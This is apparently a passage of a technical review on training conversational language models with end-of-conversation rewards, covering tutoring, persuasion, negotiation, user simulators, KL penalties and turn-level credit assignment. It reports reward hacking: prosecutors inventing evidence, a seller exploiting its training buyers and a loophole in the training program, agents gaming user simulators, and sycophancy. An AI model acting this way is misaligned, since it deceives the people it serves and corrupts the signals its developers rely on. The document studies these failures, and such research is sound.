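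A lesson's learning gain counts only if the lesson passes two gates. The first requires everything the tutor says to be correct and every student error to be dealt with by the end, which would have caught the calculator mistake. It also rejects lessons in which the tutor dictates what the student should write. The second gate forbids handing over the solution. A tutor fails it by giving the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaving only arithmetic to do. This applies even when the hint is phrased as a question, such as "2+3=?".

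A judge model votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. A lesson that fails either gate earns −0.2, however much the student improved. A lesson that passes both earns the student's learning gain, reduced if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long. The 2025 study's stricter rule worked in much the same way, but that study still measured the student's success with a test that rewarded copying.

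### What the gates changed

Macina and colleagues trained tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO and a single reward at the end of each lesson. They removed one part of the design at a time with the smallest model. The last column of the table shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's reply at the same point in a recorded lesson with a simulated student.

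| 4-billion-parameter tutor | Learning gain on the new problem | Lessons that handed over the solution | Preferred to a human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution twice as often, yet the student's learning gain was nearly the same. The 95% confidence intervals for the learning gains overlap almost completely, while those for handovers are far apart. The new test had removed most of the benefit of giving the answer but didn't penalise it. Handing over the solution therefore had an average advantage close to zero in the policy gradient, so training did little to make it rarer. Macina and colleagues also conclude that training doesn't remove a behaviour that isn't penalised.

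The researchers also trained a tutor whose messages stayed visible to the student during the test. This tutor gave away the solution in only 13% of lessons, but that figure is unreliable because 27% of its messages reached the student empty and 40% of its lessons were cut short. The untrained model's rate of 17% is also unreliable, because 70% of its messages were empty. The experiment therefore can't show whether training without the gates made the tutor give away solutions more often. The comparison also uses only one training run per version.

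The effect of the full design depended on the starting model. The 14-billion-parameter tutor handed over the solution in 98% of lessons before training and 32% afterwards. The 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9% both times, while its student's learning gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The gates didn't eliminate handovers, even though a lesson that failed any gate lost all credit for its learning gain. Different models judged the lessons in training and testing, so the tutors may have learned to satisfy the training judge without always satisfying the test judge.

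Judges can disagree greatly about what counts as giving away a solution. Macina and colleagues retested a tutor from the 2025 study and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of lessons, compared with 93% for the untrained model it was based on. In the original study, that untrained model gave away the solution in only 29.3%, so the rates from the two papers are not comparable.

The learning measure used in the retest also has limits. The 2025 tutor still produced a gain of 0.13, and every competent tutor in the comparison, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain came from the student's own attempts during the lesson. The simulated student has no lasting memory, so the test measures how useful the student's notes are, which is only part of what a person would take away from a lesson.

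Even so, the reward encouraged some recognised teaching practices that were not among its criteria. In another set of simulated lessons, requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the largest tutor's moves, and guiding questions from 23.2% to 41.4%. Supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, a drop that the second gate directly encouraged.

The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. A good teacher gradually withdraws help so that a student learns to solve problems alone, but the benefit may appear only several problems later. Each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test, so the reward couldn't reflect that benefit.

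### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a final result without training the speaking model by reinforcement learning. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is how much further towards the model's position their opinions ended up than a control group's.

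The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the speaking model then generated at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one this predictor scored highest.

In this procedure, only the predictor learned from the final opinions, and the speaking model's weights did not change. The result shows what selection for persuasion favours, but not what a policy gradient would do to the speaker over thousands of updates. Selection can only use replies that the model already writes. Among 12 candidates, a kind of reply that makes up 5% of the model's output appears at least once 46% of the time, and one that makes up 0.1% appears about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make the rarer kind common if that kind were rewarded often enough.

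Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.32 percentage points, from a baseline Hackenburg and colleagues put at 7.3 points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims among the models' factual claims by 2.22 points. For commercial models, persuasion rose by an average of only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much.

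In a separate test, the researchers did update the open models' weights, training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This was supervised fine-tuning on examples selected by their final results, and the models received no reward for new conversations of their own. The training had no significant effect on persuasion, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points.

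### Whether false claims caused the persuasion

When a model becomes more persuasive and less accurate, its false claims aren't necessarily what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whether true or false. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. This instruction also made some models' claims much less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

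False claims might therefore be a by-product of packing more information into a conversation. Across all conditions, the number of false claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not make it more persuasive. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction changed accuracy so little.

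The amount of information may not explain much of the predictor's success either. The predictor added 1.15 claims per conversation, and in the comparison of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The predictor presumably also favoured replies with more relevant or better-presented arguments.

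In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to update the weights of small Qwen3 models acting as prosecutors in historical London trials. The prosecutor had three turns to convince a simulated juror. Its reward was based on the final result, measured as the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small term for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify evidence the prosecutor had invented.

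When the juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The reward depended only on the juror's belief, so a conviction based on invented evidence earned the same reward as one based on the record.

In these trials, false information and honest tactics such as logical argument were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of conviction, even after adjusting for differences between cases and instructions. The association doesn't prove that the false information raised that probability. The juror was also a language model, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues studied people, and a false claim that works on a simulated juror may not work as well on a person.

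As training progressed, the prosecutor became worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when Wei, Desai and colleagues asked about them outside the trial, so it was not always lying deliberately.

### Wrong credit and the wrong objective

When training reinforces a bad turn, the problem may be how it assigns credit or what objective it uses. Credit is misassigned when a turn is rewarded without having improved the result, like the pointless question about the brakes in a successful bicycle negotiation. If the turn did improve the result, but the result doesn't measure what people wanted, the objective is wrong.

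Giving away answers in the 2025 study is a clear case of a wrong objective. Suppose that, at the same point in a lesson, the tutor gives the answer half the time and a hint half the time, with these average results:

| Test after the lesson | After the answer | After a hint | Credit for giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, tutor's words visible | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| New problem, tutor's words hidden | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

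Both credits are correct for their tests. With the first test, a perfect critic or a million more lessons would only make it clearer that giving the answer raises the score. Changing the test reverses the sign of the credit without any change to the training algorithm. In the actual experiment by Macina and colleagues, the new test brought the two replies closer to a tie, and giving the answer was penalized only when the gates were added.

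A developer can tell the two faults apart by returning to the same point in a conversation, trying different replies and comparing their average final scores. If the averages are the same, training credited the original reply wrongly, and more data or better credit assignment should fix the problem. If the original reply does score higher, the developer has to change what the reward measures or penalise the behaviour.

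Models trained on users' ratings learned to falsely confirm bookings. This is another case of a wrong objective, because the false confirmations did raise the ratings. A negotiator's false claim that it can go no higher is a case of wrong credit if a plain offer at the same price would have succeeded. If the offer would have failed without the claim, it is a case of a wrong objective.

With invented facts in persuasion, it is harder to tell whether the problem is misassigned credit or a flawed objective. If people respond to the amount of relevant information rather than to the inventions, the inventions get credit for the effect of the true claims around them. A method that divides the reward among turns can't separate the two when a model puts both in the same message. If the inventions do persuade, as they may have with the simulated juror, the objective is at fault.

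Whether an objective is wrong also depends on whose wishes count. Everyone involved in a maths lesson presumably wants the student to learn. In political persuasion, a campaign may want to change the listener's opinion, while the listener would prefer to hear accurate information. Even the campaign might want a different measure, because opinions recorded straight after a conversation overstate its lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o.

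## Set phrases and exploited training partners

Policy drift is any change in how a model talks during training, including changes the reward was not meant to encourage. Some phrases spread without clearly affecting the result, because every update includes chance associations between phrases and rewards. Tactics can also spread because they raise the reward, but only with the training partner. Testing the model with an unfamiliar partner helps to tell these cases apart, since a harmless phrase won't lower the reward there, while a tactic fitted to the training partner will no longer raise it.

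### When agents changed what words meant

Earlier research focused on a more basic failure, in which agents that learned from a shared goal stopped using words in their ordinary sense. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) calls this semantic drift and cites the 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues as an early report of it.

They explain it with a small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and presses a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square, and the reward depends only on the shape and the button. The players therefore earn the maximum reward whether they both use the words normally or both swap their meanings.

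Suppose the instructor sends the right message with probability i, and the executor obeys it with probability e. They succeed with probability i·e + (1 − i)(1 − e). Jacob and colleagues prove that training reverses the messages' meanings whenever i + e starts below 1. For example, an executor that initially obeys 60% of the time will learn to do the opposite of what it is told if the instructor initially sends the right message only 30% of the time.

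The researchers then trained an instructor and an executor in a strategy game, first on records of human play and then on wins and losses. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the executor sometimes built spearmen when the instructor asked for swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so this misreading helped win games. Training one executor with three instructors, each playing under different rules, reduced such mismatches by about a third. This executor won 60.7% of games when paired with an instructor trained only on records of human play, compared with 48.4% for the executor trained under one set of rules.

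Freezing one side prevents the players from reversing meanings together, because a frozen buyer still reads $40,000 as $40,000. The trained model can still adapt to that buyer's peculiarities.

### Four sellers and two new buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar tested how well a seller's training carries over to new buyers. They trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The buyer and seller want opposite things on terms such as price, but their preferences on others, such as a car's interior, may differ in ways that let both gain from a trade. Each side knows only its own priorities.

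The reward depended almost entirely on the final deal, and a failed negotiation received −0.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini played the buyer in 80% of the training scenarios and GPT-5.5 in the other 20%.

The tests used two buyers that had not taken part in training. GPT-5.6-Terra belongs to the same model family as the training buyers, while Claude Sonnet 5 comes from Anthropic. Every seller faced the same 1,152 negotiations, which covered eight kinds of business from training and one new kind, used-car sales.

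The researchers also varied the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. They trained every size at a shared rate and at three times that rate, and the smallest model also at ten times. These are the average scores with the new buyers, on the same scale as the reward but without its small deductions for malformed turns and long conversations:

| Seller | Untrained | Shared rate, 104 steps | Triple rate, 56 steps |
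|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the shared learning rate, the gain grew with model size, from almost nothing to 0.078. Much of that pattern depended on the learning rate. Tripling it helped the two smaller models considerably, even with about half as many steps. The two larger models did about as well with either run. The models also differed in more than size, since the two smaller ones have a different architecture and the largest used at least six times as much computing power as the smallest.

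Most of the gains therefore carried over to buyers the sellers had not trained with. They carried over less clearly to used cars, where only two of the eight gains in the table were distinguishable from zero. That test had 128 negotiations per seller, too few to detect small improvements reliably.

### Naming terms first

The larger sellers learned to state their terms in their first message, despite instructions to begin conversationally. Before training, the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers named a contract term in that message in only 2.4% and 26.0% of negotiations. After training at the triple rate, they did so in 76.6% and 99.7%, naming more than six terms on average. If the buyer had accepted these openings unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 0.74 and 0.76. The final deals scored about 0.13 less, so the sellers made concessions afterwards.

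Tabacof and Joglekar cite earlier findings that first offers influence agreements between language models, and that language-model buyers favour the first proposal they receive. Naming terms early may therefore exploit a weakness that the new buyers share with the training buyers. Testing with more language models would not expose such a tactic, even if people resisted it. The researchers did not isolate the effect of naming terms early, and it was not necessary for improvement. The 4.5-billion-parameter seller made the largest gain at the triple rate but named terms in its first message in only 20.7% of negotiations.

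Much of the larger sellers' gain came out of the buyer's share. In negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training, the buyer's loss at the shared rate equalled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter model, compared with 55% and 48% at the triple rate. The total value of the deals also rose, so these sellers had found more trades that suited both sides. The reward counted only the seller's share, so a trade that helped both sides earned no more credit than a concession by the buyer that was worth the same to the seller.

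### "I appreciate"

Training the smallest seller at ten times the shared rate produced the clearest drift. The table compares that model with the untrained model and the one trained at three times the shared rate.

| 2.3-billion-parameter seller | Untrained | Triple rate | Tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages beginning "I appreciate" | 16.1% | 17.5% | 53.4% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 93.9% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
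| Seller's average share in completed deals | 0.469 | 0.501 | 0.582 |
| Average score | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| Score with GPT-5.6-Terra minus score with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.175 |

The tenfold rate looks slightly better than the triple rate by average score alone, although the difference is within the margin of error. The seller reached fewer agreements but got more from each one, which outweighed the penalty for failure. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its messages.

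The trained seller improved only against the test buyer from the same model family as its training buyers. Compared with the untrained model, it scored 0.112 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.012 lower against Claude Sonnet 5, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the seller had learned to exploit the training buyers by refusing to concede. Because they tested only one buyer from each family, they cannot tell whether the whole GPT family is susceptible or GPT-5.6-Terra is a softer buyer.

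The seller also seems to have learned to exploit a loophole in the training program. When a seller accepted an offer during training, the program applied any extra terms the seller attached, even if the buyer had never offered them. The test program ignored these extra terms, but the tenfold seller still attached them to 56% of the acceptances that closed its deals, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers and those trained at the shared rate.

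Other changes had no plausible use. The seller left stray brackets from its formal offers in 91.6% of its messages to the buyer, and sometimes sent unfilled template text such as "[mention your specialty]".

The phrase "I appreciate" is harder to interpret, because acknowledging an offer is ordinary courtesy, while flattery is praise meant to please. In a car sale, the 12-billion-parameter model, acting as the seller, thanked the buyer for keeping the premium interior, then accepted the buyer's price on the condition that the deal include a service plan and accessories. The thanks may have softened the demand or made no difference.

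Because the reward came from the contract, training could keep reinforcing "I appreciate" only if the phrase improved the deal. The triple-rate seller scored about as well while using it barely more often than the untrained model, so the phrase was not necessary for the gain. Frequent use of the phrase alone does not prove that the reward favoured flattery. A direct test would keep the offer fixed, add or remove the phrase, and compare the final deals.

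Stock openings also appeared in sellers that did well against more than one buyer. The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the triple rate began 30.3% of its messages with the same three words, compared with 14.4% at the shared rate. It scored almost equally well against both buyers and closed every negotiation. Its repetition may annoy people, but there is no evidence in the results that the repetition came from exploiting the GPT buyers.

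### One run per setting

Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model once at each learning rate. The 1,152 test negotiations measure fairly precisely how that particular seller performs, but not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training with different random choices.

A single run shows that this reward and these buyers can produce a seller whose gain depends on the buyer. It cannot show how often that happens, whether the tenfold rate would usually cause it, or whether "I appreciate" would become common again. If several new runs all settled on that phrase, the reward or the starting model would be a likely cause. If each settled on a different phrase, chance would be the better explanation.

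The comparison of model sizes has the same limit. The researchers had only one run for each of four models, and the models spanned two architectures. That was too little data to support a general law relating size to improvement, so they did not fit one.

### A user that is too predictable

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a predictable simulated user and a more varied one. The agents handle requests such as bookings and returns by talking to the user and changing records in a database. The reward depends on whether the database ends up in the right state, but the training recipe also penalises individual turns that break a rule or undo progress, so the reward is not purely outcome-based. The recipe also sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero.

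The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user at a temperature of 0.1 or 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, the model picks the more likely one about 98% of the time at 0.1. The low-temperature user therefore tends to give much the same reply whenever the agent says the same thing.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version of the user. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. It also kept performing well on a separate set of customer-service tasks as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user.

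When GPT-4.1 played the user, the same agent improved early in training and then got worse. In the retail tasks, its score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user received lower rewards during training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved. It eventually overtook the other agent, so a developer who compared only training rewards would have chosen the worse one.

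Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that an agent might, for example, learn phrasings that draw extra hints from the simulator. The scores fit that explanation but don't show any such phrasing. The agent may also have lost the ability to handle replies that the predictable simulator never gave. The decline depended on which model simulated the user, since it did not occur with DeepSeek-V3.2.

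### Simulated users and people

More varied wording does not make a simulator respond as a person would. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used a profile of each participant to play that person in separate conversations with the same models.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the simulated users' messages averaged 3.41 for excessive praise and unwarranted agreement, while people's averaged 1.18. The simulated users' messages averaged 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28 for people's, which were often short and informal.

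When a person became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next message, but when a simulated user did so, the model tended to become slightly less sycophantic. These are correlations, and the researchers did not alter individual messages to test cause and effect. Still, a simulator that gets the average tone wrong may also misrepresent how a conversation develops.

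The behavior of simulated users affects credit assignment because the policy gradient averages over the histories that occur in training. If these users agree with almost everything, the model trains on few histories in which someone objects or loses patience. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model can exploit an agreeable simulator and learn to win its approval instead of completing the task.

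However, a model that learned to flatter simulated users might also please people. After accounting for length and other traits, people and simulated users in *PRISM-X* showed a similar preference for the more sycophantic models. Human participants' ratings were about 2.25 points higher, out of 100, for each extra point of sycophancy. No model in the study learned from the simulated users, so the study cannot show which habits they would reinforce.

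Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained models with simulated users and then tested them on people. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, with judge models giving each whole conversation one score. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had written to chatbots.

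Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant improved by only 12 points with the simulator that had learned from real messages. In a writing study, 283 people preferred its replies to the untrained assistant's 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. The judges, reward and starting model were the same for both trained assistants, so the choice of simulator probably caused the difference. The study shows that an assistant can make a large gain with its training partner, and even a smaller gain with another simulator, without any detectable benefit to people. It doesn't show that the first assistant had found a specific trick, and the participants compared replies instead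 of scoring whole conversations.

On a benchmark built from real requests, Suh and colleagues found no significant benefit from using a larger, newer role-playing model as the user, but enlarging the simulator trained on real messages helped.

Strong models may be poor stand-ins for users partly because they are so cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users but more than 82% with each of three leading models playing the user. An agent trained with a purpose-built user simulator averaged 29.5 with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The test users were all language models, so the improvement with people may differ.

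### What a KL penalty restrains

The KL penalty grows with the distance between the trained policy π and the starting model π₀, which is

KL = E[ log( π(a | h) / π₀(a | h) ) ]

where E is the average over the replies a that the trained policy writes after each history h. Consider only whether a message begins with "I appreciate". Raising the share of such messages from 16.1% to 53.4% gives

0.534 · log(0.534 / 0.161) + 0.466 · log(0.466 / 0.839) ≈ 0.37

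The result would be the same for a lie or a useful question that had spread equally far.

The penalty works best on wording that doesn't affect the reward, but it takes effect only after the wording has drifted. A higher learning rate makes each random change larger, so this wording can drift further in a fixed number of steps.

The penalty only limits how far a habit spreads if the habit raises the reward. A phrase that adds 0.07 to the reward would rise from 16.1% to about 52% under the ideal policy in Shapira and colleagues' derivation, with the penalty weight of 0.04 that Tabacof and Joglekar used. This figure is only a rough guide, because actual training stops well before this ideal and GRPO rescales the rewards, but it illustrates that a modest benefit can outweigh the penalty.

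Some developers also watch the measured KL as a warning sign, assuming that a model far from its starting point is more likely to have gone wrong. In the Gemma study, the 31-billion-parameter seller at the triple rate had moved furthest by step 56, with a KL of 0.437, but it passed all four checks the researchers had set in advance. The smallest seller at the tenfold rate had a lower KL, 0.313, but failed three checks and exploited the training buyers.

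The larger seller's high KL may be partly due to naming terms early. The share of its first messages that named terms rose from 26.0% to 99.7%. By the calculation above, that change alone gives about 1.3 for the first message, more than three times the figure for "I appreciate". The logged values also came from training conversations, in which every buyer was a GPT model, so nobody could have learned from them that a tactic would fail with Claude Sonnet 5.

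Comparing KL across models of different sizes may be part of the problem. Among the smallest sellers, KL was 0.047 at the triple rate, where training went well, and 0.313 at the tenfold rate, where it did not. A large rise in KL may therefore still be a good reason to inspect a model, but a single threshold for all four sizes would have flagged the 31-billion-parameter seller first.

Tabacof and Joglekar instead judged the sellers by their behaviour. They checked whether the deal rate fell as deals became more profitable, whether malformed turns increased, and whether conversations ran to the limit, and they also read transcripts. They compared results by buyer family and counted repeated openings only in later rounds. They classed the 31-billion-parameter seller's repetition as a failure after seeing its results.

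## Dividing the final reward among the turns

Basic GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, so researchers have tried to divide the credit more finely. Most of their methods give the training algorithm extra information about individual turns, which can come from a check on each turn, a model that reads the finished conversation, the user's next message, or a running record of the user's mood.

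### A reward for each turn

Wei and colleagues compared terminal and delayed rewards with per-turn rewards. Per-turn rewards contain the same scores as delayed ones, but training applies each score at the turn it was given for. Comparing delayed with per-turn rewards therefore separates the value of the extra information from the value of assigning it to the right turn.

In their version of GRPO, the model writes several alternative replies to the same history, and each reply's turn reward is compared with those of the alternatives. This gives a turn advantage Tₖ for turn k. The final reward gives an outcome advantage O in the usual way. In a conversation of K turns, turn k then receives

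Tₖ + α · Tₖ₊₁ + … + α^(K−k) · O

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later results. The last turn receives only O.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in two turns, a search followed by an answer. With the terminal reward, the model stopped making working searches and got 0% of the test questions right. The delayed reward, which added scores for the search, raised this to 33.5%, and the per-turn reward raised it to 50.1%. Adding the search scores made the larger difference, but changing where they were applied added another 16.6 percentage points. Part of that second gain may come from the per-turn formula giving the search scores more weight.

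The method becomes impractical in longer conversations because every turn except the last needs its own set of alternatives. With eight alternatives and six turns, one scenario would require 8⁵ = 32,768 conversations. All of them would also need the same number of turns.

PPO avoids this branching because its critic supplies the comparison. Wei and colleagues had a judge model score each turn of a longer search task and added the score as a reward at the end of that turn. Across seven question sets, the average share of correct answers rose from 43.2% with only the terminal reward to 44.7%, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 89.5% to 99.9%. The gain in accuracy was small, perhaps because the critic was already dividing the final reward among the turns.

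Turn rewards did badly when each conversation was split into one training example per turn. Accuracy fell to 29.3%, and the model often earned high turn rewards but a low final reward. The turn rewards were not the only cause, because splitting the conversations also hurt training with the final reward, where accuracy reached only 33.5%.

### Attribution after the conversation has ended

It is harder for a program to judge whether a remark helped to persuade someone than whether a search worked. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this judgment by reading the conversation after it has ended. The conversations take place in SOTOPIA, a role-play environment in which two characters have private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy.

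GPT-4o gives each message a contribution score between 0 and 1, and the message's reward is

goal score for the whole conversation × contribution score

Suppose the bicycle negotiation earned 0.7, and the judge gave full marks to the lie and the remark about the tyres but none to the question about the brakes. The lie and the remark would each get a reward of 0.7, and the question would get 0. The rewards don't have to add up to the final score.

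A reward model then learns to predict these values from the conversation so far, and GRPO trains the policy on single replies, using the predictions as rewards. At that stage, the policy no longer learns from how its own conversations end.

Yu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the score. The table gives each one's average goal score in 14 difficult scenarios, as rated by GPT-4o on a scale of 0 to 10.

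| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Full score for every message | 5.61 |
| Full score for one selected message | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the full score | 6.74 |
| Separate contribution score for each message | 7.21 |
| Contribution scores for the goal, the relationship and knowledge gained | 7.81 |

The second row resembles outcome-only training, but its reward model learned to predict the whole conversation's score from single messages. GRPO would have compared complete conversations by their actual results, so the gap between 5.61 and 7.21 doesn't measure the gain over outcome-only training.

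The full design's score fell from 7.81 to 6.69 when the judge labelled each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. Adding the relationship and knowledge scores raised GPT-4o's rating of the goal by 0.60 points but the human rating by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89.

The contribution scores are also GPT-4o's estimates of what helped. Four people who labelled 20 conversations broadly agreed with them (correlations of 0.64 to 0.77), but nobody replaced a message and replayed the conversation to see whether the result changed.

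Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better result, so even a perfect judge should give it a high score if asked only about contribution. Their best model also became somewhat worse at keeping its character's secrets. Across all 90 scenarios, it averaged −0.61 on a scale from −10 to 0, compared with −0.09 after imitation and −0.06 after training on goal contributions alone.

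A method by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, needs no judge. It trains a second language model so that a score Sₖ for each turn, summed over the conversation, predicts the final result. Each score measures how much more likely the second model finds the turn than a fixed reference model does. In the normalised version, turn k receives

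R · exp(Sₖ / η) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ / η)

where R is the final reward and η controls how evenly the formula spreads it. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and η = 1, a final reward of 0.7 becomes 0.47, 0.17 and 0.06.

The researchers report better results in maths tutoring, document writing and medical advice than from giving every turn the full reward. But the final score is still the only input, so the second model can make the same mistake as a critic and credit compliments that accompany success without causing it.

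### The user's next message as evidence

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (August 2026) uses the user's reaction to assign credit. Its method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), trains customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. A program checks the database at the end and gives a final reward of 0 or 1.

The simulator attaches a private label to each of its messages. FACA gives the agent's preceding turn +1 if the user confirms something, closes the conversation or reveals information that the agent asked for. The turn gets −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. FACA compares this value f with the values at the same turn number in the other rollouts and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage:

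outcome advantage + 0.5 · (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f)

Suppose the user reacts well to the third turn in three rollouts and badly to it in a fourth rollout. The third turn then gets an extra +0.29 in each of the first three rollouts and −0.87 in the fourth.

The comparison with outcome-only GRPO is unusually well controlled. Both versions used the same starting model, simulator, visible conversation and training settings, and the researchers trained each version three times at each model size. Averaged over nine sets of tasks, the success rate rose from 34.7% with outcome-only GRPO to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

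Two sets of telecom tasks account for about 64% of the smaller model's gain and 97% of the larger model's. In these tasks, the user carries out steps on a phone and reports what happened, so the user's next message shows whether the agent's instruction worked. In the other seven sets, the larger model improved by an average of only 0.4 percentage points.

In further tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, one run each, the reactions improved on outcome-only training only when they were matched to the right turns. Average success was 34.7% with outcome-only training, 39.4% with correctly matched reactions, 33.9% when the reactions were shifted by one turn and 32.7% when they were randomised. Reversing the sign of the reactions cut success to 15.1%, so a turn signal can push a model well away from the result developers want even when finishing the task is still rewarded.

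That is a concern because a user's reaction does not measure honesty. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, a clear refusal may prompt a challenge and score −1, while a misleading reassurance may prompt a confirmation and score +1. The final check would catch an unauthorised refund, but not a false reassurance that leaves the database correct. Across training, 39% of the smaller model's groups and 31% of the larger model's contained only successes or only failures. In those groups the outcome advantage was zero, so the user's reactions alone determined which replies training favoured.

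The paper does not report whether its agents became more evasive. It describes the labels as evidence of progress, not of the user's feelings, and limits their weight to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

### Changes in a simulated user's mood

In two methods for emotional conversations, a language model updates numbers after every reply to describe the simulated user's state, and training credits the reply with the change in those numbers.

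*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores the user's negative emotion and the user's relationship with the model, each from 0 to 100. A turn's reward is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship score, divided by 100. The final reward measures how far the user has moved from the starting state towards a target set for that scenario, or towards a failure state.

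Adding the turn rewards directly would give extra credit to every turn of a conversation that went well. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the conversation's average turn reward:

outcome advantage + 15 · (turn reward − average turn reward in this conversation)

If three turns earn 0.10, −0.05 and 0.01, the average is 0.02 and the adjustments are +1.20, −1.05 and −0.15. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the total.

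Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, track three kinds of unmet need for empathy and calculate the user's distance from a state in which all three are satisfied. The turn reward rₜ is the reduction in that distance. There is no separate final reward. Each turn's credit is half long-run and half immediate:

0.5 · normalised (rₜ + 0.95 · rₜ₊₁ + 0.95² · rₜ₊₂ + …) + 0.5 · normalised rₜ

The long-run half compares a turn with the turns of the same number in the other rollouts, because the typical size of this half changes systematically over a conversation. The immediate half compares a turn with every turn in the group.

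EIBench's method therefore keeps the final result as one number for the whole conversation and uses the changes in mood to adjust each turn. MICA's method computes all credit from those changes, and a reply can receive credit for progress that comes several turns later.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without the turn rewards and scored it on a scale from −100 to 100. The untrained model averaged −22.4. Outcome-only training raised the average to −4.9, turn rewards without the subtraction raised it to +10.0, and the full method raised it to +22.4. With a different model playing the users, the fully trained model scored +16.6, so most of the improvement carried over.

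The study by Zhang and colleagues also contains a close match for outcome-only training, although they describe it as GRPO with the same turn signal. This version adds up the reductions in distance over the conversation. The intermediate distances cancel, leaving the starting distance minus the final one, which depends only on how the conversation ends. These are the average scores on EMPA, a test of multi-turn emotional support, over three runs for each trained model:

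| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO with the summed reward | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
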